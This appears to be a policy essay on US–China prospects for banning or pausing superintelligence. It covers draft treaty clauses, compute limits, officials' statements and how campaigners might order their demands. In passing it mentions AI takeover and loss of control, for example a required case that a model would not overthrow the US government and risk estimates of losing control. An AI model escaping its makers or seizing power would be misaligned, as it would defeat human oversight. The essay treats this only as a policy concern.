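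Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the agreement's Executive Council reaches consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Together they could lift the ban for the whole world, and either could block this. Other countries could only recommend changes. In 1995, by contrast, every NPT member had an equal vote on extension. The draft's arrangement suits the two countries whose consent matters most, but it may put off smaller ones, which would share the danger without a vote. It could also make withdrawal more tempting, because if one of the two wanted to restart development and the other refused, leaving would be the only lawful way to do so.

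The draft separates amendments from technical changes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, but a technical body could propose a new limit. In an emergency, the body's director could impose one for 30 days without waiting for the council. Review conferences would meet every three years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit three years from now could produce a system that would take 27 times as much computation today. The draft also restricts research into algorithms, which should slow this progress, but a fixed limit would probably still become too loose between reviews.

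The full agreement would not begin at once. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in six stages:

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, rule out first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin sharing information |
| 2 | They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of major training runs |
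| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them |
| 4 | The international agreement takes effect |
| 5 | Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | They build superintelligence safely |

The first two stages require much less than a ban or a pause, so governments could begin them without agreeing on how long a halt should last. But none of the stages has a date, and a government could sincerely support the early ones and still refuse the fourth, while development continued throughout. The last stage also shows that the plan is far from a promise never to build superintelligence, so supporters of a truly permanent ban might object to it.

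### What is notice worth if breakout takes months?

The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal was useful when building a bomb took years. A country that already had the chips and researchers for superintelligence might need much less time. If building it takes six months and the treaty also requires three months' notice, a country that obeys the rules until it leaves gives its rivals nine months to respond. They have six months if it starts forbidden work on the day it gives notice, and two if it has already worked in secret for four months before giving notice.

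A longer notice period does not help much if the country keeps its chips and stops obeying the agreement. At the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100, 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, roughly 300 times the draft's limit for a single training run, and more than 1,200 times the limit in a year. Nobody knows whether either amount would be enough for superintelligence.

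Scher and colleagues would require a country withdrawing from their proposed treaty to give 12 months' notice and disarm during that time. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires one year. The departing country would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other countries could still take "Protective Actions," ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the disarmament rules go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

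The clause would probably be a strong deterrent for a small country. Without chips, it would have to rebuild its data centres while other countries refused to supply it, which could take many years. But the clause is much weaker against the United States or China. Either could give notice and keep its chips, and the other would then have to choose between letting it do so and attacking a nuclear power.

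Scher and colleagues mention several ways to reduce the need for force but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's AI chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Each method would raise the penalty for withdrawing, which Helfer's argument implies would give governments a reason not to join. For the first method, an American president would have to persuade the Senate that China should be able to switch off American data centres.

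According to the web page, governments would not want to leave if they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including them. That could be true of a government certain of the danger, but withdrawal clauses matter most when a government changes its mind or starts to think that a rival will build superintelligence first and survive.

A temporary pause gives every country years of notice before the limits end, but companies could use that time to prepare to restart. Negotiators could require renewal talks to begin two years before the pause expired and keep the limits in force while the talks continued. They could also require countries to reduce their stocks of chips before the pause expired, as Scher and colleagues require of a country that withdraws. Governments that had accepted a pause because it was temporary would probably resist both requirements, since either could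 delay the restart they had been promised.

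## What limits have the United States and China said they would accept?

Neither government has said publicly that it would accept a permanent or temporary halt to superintelligence. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to alert each other to serious incidents. President Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" without describing them, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions. Apart from the undefined guardrails, these commitments concern how governments use AI and what they tell each other, whereas a ban or a pause would restrict what companies build.

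### What American officials have said

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage super intelligence," according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He was referring to AI of every kind, not just machines that far surpass humans. In the same speech he announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

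The new name could complicate negotiations. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so a ban on it would forbid all AI, and American officials would need another term for the systems that campaigners want to prohibit.

Trump's speech did leave some room for enforcement. In the longer passage quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in" if necessary. This suggests he would rather prosecute misuse afterwards than restrict development in advance.

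A week later Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might notice that a company was approaching superintelligence, but none of these measures would make the company stop.

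Trump's tone changed somewhat after the midterm elections. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that he still rejected global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day he told reporters at the White House that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and President Xi Jinping would set joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for Trump. At the time, technology outages in the United States were putting him under pressure and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The two positions are compatible, because Trump objects to a worldwide regulator but might accept a deal between two governments.

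Trump also gave a rough idea of his limit. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Taken literally, that would rule out a permanent ban and most long pauses. Suppose that $10 trillion of company value depends on continued frontier progress. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year halt would destroy about $0.9 trillion, and the loss would reach $2 trillion after about two years and four months. If only $5 trillion were at stake, the halt could last more than five years before the loss reached $2 trillion. Trump was presumably not proposing an exact threshold, but his objection applies much more strongly to a ban than to a short pause.

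### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials speak more warmly about safety than American officials do, but have been no more specific about a halt. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The phrase dates back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in October 2023.

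China's proposals for governing AI emphasize access to the technology as much as its dangers. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to help poorer countries benefit from AI. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Xi Jinping said that month that no single country should dominate AI (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). China would therefore probably object to a halt that preserved the American lead.

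In September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". In the remarks published in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Amodei's essay had also proposed tighter limits on China's access to chips, so Guo may have been responding more to that than to the slowdown.

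Other Chinese officials have taken AI's dangers seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system "for preventing and managing AI security risks", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). But "AI security" can cover cyberattacks and political control as well as a superintelligence that escapes its makers.

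China might approach a superintelligence ban as it has approached a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that the ban they supported would not cover development. They also defined such weapons narrowly, requiring among other things that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. That would exclude nearly any weapon a military would want to buy. Beijing could similarly endorse a ban on "uncontrollable" superintelligence that still let Chinese companies continue their research.

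Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement as individuals. Their signatures suggest that well-connected Chinese academics can openly support a conditional prohibition, but are weak evidence that the leadership would support one.

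Chinese institutes close to the government are not much more help in guessing what it will do. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (June 2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, opens with a call for the two countries to develop and govern AI together. Guo had used nearly the same words a month earlier.

### The AI dialogue and its November exchange

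American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026, the two countries' presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a session held shortly before the September summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting came earlier.

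After the September summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the dialogue is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The White House nevertheless said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Americans promised another exchange "by" November, and the Chinese promised one "in" November.

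Bessent set out an agenda for the exchange in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but he listed no limit on development. Shared testing methods would be more useful for a conditional prohibition than for a permanent ban.

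Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump's joint guardrails also had no published text or timetable, so the November exchange produced no announced limit on building AI.

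The military understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House included the 2024 commitment in its written account of the meeting. For the newer understanding, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not explained how either side would monitor the other.

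Both militaries are meanwhile moving towards using more AI. Frudd notes that the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. That goal conflicts with human review, which takes time.

### Has either government distinguished a permanent limit from a temporary one?

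Neither government has publicly distinguished a permanent limit on superintelligence from a temporary one. Trump's comments on regulation were about its scope and cost, while Xi's were about human control and which countries should share in AI's benefits.

Xi wants AI always to remain under human control, and Bessent said humans should always be involved in military decisions. These statements are the closest either side has come to permanent language. The principles have no expiry date, but they apply to how people use AI, so a company could build a superintelligence and claim to comply with both, as long as it also claimed to control the system.

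Any claim that China or the United States would prefer a ban to a pause, or a pause to a ban, is therefore an inference from officials' statements on other matters. Analysts and campaigners have drawn three quite different conclusions.

### Will neither side give up the prize?

On one view, both governments want superintelligence too much to renounce it, so they could accept at most a short pause that each observes only while the other does. Amodei comes close to this view, since he wants an extra year or two for safety work but considers stopping AI development infeasible. He also thinks a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Gan's model likewise supports a short halt.

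Most of the evidence comes from American officials. Trump has repeatedly said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". In June, Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September, he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

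These remarks are strong evidence that the United States would not pause without China, but weaker evidence that it would reject a mutual ban. Bessent fears that China will win, but China could not win a race to superintelligence if inspectors ensured that neither country built it. He might still refuse a mutual ban because he doubted the inspectors or wanted the United States to win, but he has not publicly had to choose.

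Another of Bessent's arguments counts against even a short reciprocal pause. He told CNBC that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". On this view, a pause would be dangerous as long as existing Chinese models remained in use, because attackers could keep adapting them while American defences stopped improving. Negotiators would probably have to exempt defensive work, which is hard to separate from other frontier research.

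There is less evidence about China's ambitions. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said the company's long-term goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba does not speak for the Chinese government, but Beijing has considerable influence over the country's technology companies and could have discouraged him.

### Does a pause look like a trick?

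Others argue that each government would see a temporary pause as a way for its rival to gain ground, whereas a mutual renunciation would give neither side a race to prepare for. The first claim has good support in China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of provisions to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

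Suspicion was already high for other reasons. Days before the essay appeared, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry rejected the claim and accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the proposal for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips.

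Beijing could see a pause as containment, and American officials could be equally suspicious of it. Bessent thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry and is probably many years behind. A pause that stopped model training but not chipmaking would give China time to catch up, and the United States would face a stronger competitor when training resumed.

The second half of the argument, that renouncing superintelligence would look fairer, has much less evidence. Scher and colleagues come closest to making the case, since their draft treaty would have both countries give up superintelligence with no scheduled restart. But Global Times objected to chip controls, not to the length of the slowdown, and Lee was also talking about chips. A permanent ban would probably need strict controls on advanced chips for as long as it lasted. If the United States kept its lead in ordinary AI throughout,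 Chinese officials could describe the ban as indefinite containment.

A better test would be to offer Beijing two versions of both the ban and the pause, one that keeps American chip controls and one that relaxes them. If Chinese officials rejected both agreements while the controls stayed in place but would consider both if they were relaxed, duration would not be the main obstacle. Trump has shown little sign of offering such a trade. On 20 November he said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

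### Does Beijing fear losing control more than it wants superintelligence?

A more hopeful interpretation is that the Chinese Communist Party would not want any system powerful enough to displace it. Tegmark argued similarly in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* that the United States and China each had selfish reasons to stop their own companies from building AI that nobody could control. In 2023 Musk said he had warned Chinese leaders that a superintelligence could take power from the Party, and that the warning seemed to resonate. His account is second-hand, and his large car factory in Shanghai gives him a financial interest in China, but the concern he describes is plausible because the Party censors chatbots and is unlikely to welcome one it cannot control.

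Xi's repeated references to human control fit this interpretation, as does China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services. A government that mainly wanted useful applications would lose relatively little from a narrow ban on superintelligence.

But a government that wants to control a technology may still want to have it. A leadership that feared an uncontrolled superintelligence might work harder to build a controlled one, particularly if it expected the Americans to be careless. China also did not join the September 2026 appeal by the leaders of more than 20 countries for binding safety measures, even though the appeal, much like Xi, called for human direction and oversight of advanced AI. Beijing may have disliked the drafters or the details, but its absence suggests that it can agree with the principle without accepting every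 binding rule based on it.

Xi also risks little by calling for safety while Trump rejects global regulation, because nobody is likely to accept the offer and ask for inspections. A specific Chinese proposal, such as a limit on the size of training runs with access for foreign inspectors, would be much better evidence of what limits China would accept.

If this interpretation is right, it supports a conditional prohibition at least as well as a permanent ban, because a government worried about losing control would want development stopped until it was confident it could keep control, and might then want to resume.

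### Could other countries refuse?

Trump said in November that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. Other governments could still undermine an agreement by hosting data centres or supplying chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing heavily in computing, France is home to Mistral, a leading developer, and Russia might refuse to let its rivals inspect it. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them.

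Most of these countries depend on at least one of the two powers. The United States can withhold chips, software and military protection, while China dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. TechRadar reports that the American restrictions from November already cover Chinese firms that rent computing power in overseas data centres. Trump has also said he will stop American companies from building data centres abroad, which would keep more of their computing power under American law.

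This leverage would work best against a country that wanted to start a new frontier project and needed thousands of imported chips. It would be less effective against one that already had a large stock of chips or could download and run a dangerous model. The United States and China would also have to use their leverage together. If one offered chips to a country that the other was punishing, that country could refuse the agreement and still get chips.

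Many smaller countries would probably need persuading more than coercing. The leaders who signed the September appeal already want binding rules, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged the United States and China to start a dialogue like the one between the Cold War superpowers. Countries that hope AI will make them richer, including some of China's 28 partners, may be harder to persuade. They might accept a narrow ban on superintelligence if they could keep using other AI, but a pause on all frontier models would delay the benefits that China had promised to share.

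## Should campaigners ask for the ban or the pause first?

One argument for asking for a permanent ban first is that it makes a pause look moderate, and so easier to win. The two best-known experiments on this idea only partly support it. In one, people were more willing to grant a small request after refusing a large one, but only if the same person made both. In the other, a moderate group became more popular when another group used radical tactics, but not when that group had radical goals.

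### What the campaign groups want

Stop AI, an American protest group, wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. The group argues in its proposal that no experiment could prove such a system would stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". It asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4 and forbid new ones. It also wants a federal AI agency whose members must believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible, so the agency would presumably never certify a system as safe.

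The proposal covers far more than superintelligence. It would ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and eventually any neural network trained with more than 10^12 operations. An H100 chip, at the rate used earlier, performs that many operations in about 1/400 of a second. The limit seems to be based on a confusion between total computation and computing speed, because the proposal compares it with the speed of IBM's Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In its pinned post on Bluesky, Stop AI asks for much less, a "permanent global ban" on artificial superintelligence. A legislator who wanted to satisfy the group would need to find out which ban it wants.

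Other groups want limits that could end. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, proposes a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2024, the British group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for laws and institutions that would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition could also end if its two conditions were met.

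Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco in July 2026, makes the narrowest demand. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), the group wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Executives could make that promise without stopping any work yet.

### Does a large demand make a smaller one look reasonable?

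In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. An experimenter stopped students on campus and asked them to counsel young offenders, unpaid, for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused. The experimenter then asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. Among students who heard only the zoo request, 17% agreed. When the experimenter described both options and asked students to do either one, 25% agreed to the trip. Each group had 24 students.

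In a second experiment, a different person sometimes made the smaller request. Students agreed to it 56% of the time when the same person made both requests, 32% when they heard only the smaller one, and 11% when a second person made the smaller one. These groups were even smaller, so the drop from 32% to 11% could be due to chance, but the second person clearly gained nothing from the first refusal. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people feel obliged to return a concession, and someone who never made the large request hasn't conceded anything. A preregistered replication published in 2021 also found that the original technique worked.

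This counts against having Stop AI demand a ban and PauseAI then ask for a pause, because PauseAI would not have conceded anything. A senator who proposed a ban and then offered to settle for a pause would be closer to the successful version of the experiment. But legislators are experienced negotiators and may recognise an opening bid, and a pause, which would be costly for companies, is a much bigger request than the experiment's afternoon at the zoo.

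In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how one group in a movement affects support for another. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement, whose goals and tactics varied. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, but radical goals did not have this effect. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more.

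An organisation that calls for a permanent ban through reports and petitions should therefore not expect to help a group that wants a pause. Stop AI, which blocks the entrances to company offices, might help more, although it rejects violence and its tactics are milder than those in the experiments. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's civil disobedience to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

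In a field study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, but the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so other events may have contributed.

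Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil as proof that barricades can win major political demands. It credits the group with winning an end to new British oil and gas licences, a policy that would let existing fields keep producing. That is closer to a freeze than to destroying every model as capable as GPT-4.

Stop AI also hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold taken from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on civil resistance. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, roughly 12 times the highest common estimate of attendance at the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York. Chenoweth's figure came from campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence, so it is weak evidence about how many people it takes to ban a technology.

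### What could a pause achieve first?

A pause can attract people who want superintelligence eventually. Carlsmith, for example, thinks never building it would be "a serious mistake", but supports efforts to slow development where safety requires it. Sloan joined the San Francisco march because its demand was so specific, and writes that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He is only one marcher, but campaigners for a broad permanent ban would have to replace supporters like him.

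Enforcing a pause would also give governments skills they would need to enforce a ban. Even a short pause would require them to find out who owns large numbers of chips, inspect data centres and decide which safety research to allow. They would gain none of these skills from a failed campaign for a ban, though it might change public opinion.

Carlsmith wants governments to have the means to slow AI down before they are sure they will need them. He would rather apply safety standards at each new stage of development than rely on one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. His rough test is whether another year of delay reduces the danger by more than the harm it causes. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence could eliminate both, another year's delay would be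 worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks safety research could keep achieving that yearly reduction for years, but maybe not for decades.

Carlsmith is wary of very high standards for lifting a halt, such as formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. The Future of Life Institute's condition could keep development stopped even after his own test for resuming was met. He prefers a halt with a plan for restarting, but he admits in a footnote that "just shut it all down" is simpler and may better match what many people in the coalition want.

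A pause could also discredit the people who asked for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be more useful. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried about temporarily banning large training runs while algorithms and hardware kept improving. He thought that if people came to feel the ban's advocates had "cried wolf", progress after the ban could be much faster than it would have been without one.

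British opponents of slavery faced a similar choice in 1787. They formed a society to abolish the slave trade and left slavery itself for later, although one founder, Granville Sharp, wanted to attack both. Planters warned that the campaign would lead to emancipation, and its leaders in Parliament denied seeking immediate emancipation. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Winning the smaller demand did not prevent the larger one, but the larger one took another 26 years. The ban on the trade was permanent, so the case is better evidence for starting with a narrow demand than for starting with a temporary one.

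### How a critic answered a conditional prohibition

In a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, Max Tegmark defended the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition. Ball doubted that lawmakers could define superintelligence, and he also argued that the condition itself was dangerous. In the transcript published with The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he predicted that governments would in practice allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7. Somebody would then have to build at least large parts of GPT-7 to find out whether it was safe. Governments would license one group to do so, giving it a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. An unconditional ban would not need such a group, which may be why Ball said elsewhere that he would not have objected to a flat "never".

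Tegmark moved from a prohibition to licensing, and then to a single light requirement that a company make a good quantitative case, before launching a system, that the system would not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would not worry much about a law that only required the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he expected that any real regulator would take on other matters, such as job losses, and that threatened industries would use it to block products that would benefit everyone else. He preferred to let courts deal with most harms as they arose and to develop standards over a decade or more. Tegmark replied that superintelligence might arrive before the standards did.

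Unlike Cialdini's students, Ball didn't meet Tegmark partway. He observed in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition, as if the retreat had exposed the weakness of the original demand. But he said he would have reacted less strongly to a statement asking what test results companies should guarantee. This one debate between committed opponents shows that a concession can damage a campaigner's credibility, but it doesn't show how undecided legislators would respond.

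Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague. He wanted to show that most people favoured some restriction and leave lawmakers to work out the details. He claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but Hardin reports the underlying finding as only 5% supporting unregulated development. Many of the other 95% may want ordinary regulation. Vague wording can attract many supporters, but legislators cannot tell from it which limit those supporters want.

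The two men also disagreed widely about the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later said he had made up the number on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if it remained unregulated. If the risk is 0.01%, even a short pause looks wasteful, so it would matter little to Ball whether campaigners asked for the ban or the pause first.

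Evidence has changed his mind before. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but the next year he supported SB 53, a narrower bill. He said this was partly because OpenAI's o1 model, which could reason through problems step by step, had convinced him that AI might soon help people make biological weapons.

### Could each demand damage the other?

If campaigners ask for a ban first, companies have good reason to treat a later request for a pause as a disguised ban. Supporters of a pause sometimes add to that suspicion. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early AI Impacts essay in favour of restraint, acknowledges that halting work until people are confident it is safe "might mean a permanent end to some systems".

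Bostrom expects a government moratorium to be more likely to become permanent if it follows a popular campaign that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. That would be an argument for Stop AI to start the popular campaign now, but it also gives a company deciding whether to tolerate a two-year pause a reason to resist any pause that grows out of a campaign for a ban.

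His simplest model of timing shows why he would regret a permanent halt. It considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If *p* is the chance that launching today would kill everyone and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

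where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. With a 50% risk that safety work cuts by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If safety work halves the risk each year, it is about four. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in the present circumstances, and Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission. Bostrom leaves them for later work, and counting them could justify a much longer wait.

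In this model, someone who plans to wait nine years before launching will still want to launch when the nine years are up. Bostrom suggests two reasons why real decision-makers might not. People often give far too much weight to immediate discomfort, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, so they could postpone the launch every time the date arrived. Even without that bias, whoever is in charge at the time might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one country or an international body controlled the timing. But a long pause would probably need such a body to enforce it.

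Some opponents would reject either demand. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that even a global pause that worked would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would make permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Promising a short pause won't win over someone with that objection.

Supporters of a ban worry instead that people will settle for the pause. Once a pause was law, donors and volunteers might feel the emergency was over, and legislators could cite it as a reason to refuse anything stronger. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, mandatory standards drew support away from a temporary ban. A pause might likewise draw support away from a permanent one, though none of the polls described earlier offered that choice. If the pause then expired, campaigners would have to rebuild their movement to win a ban. They could reduce this risk by asking for a pause that ends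 only when legislators vote to end it, but opponents would then have better grounds for calling it a ban.
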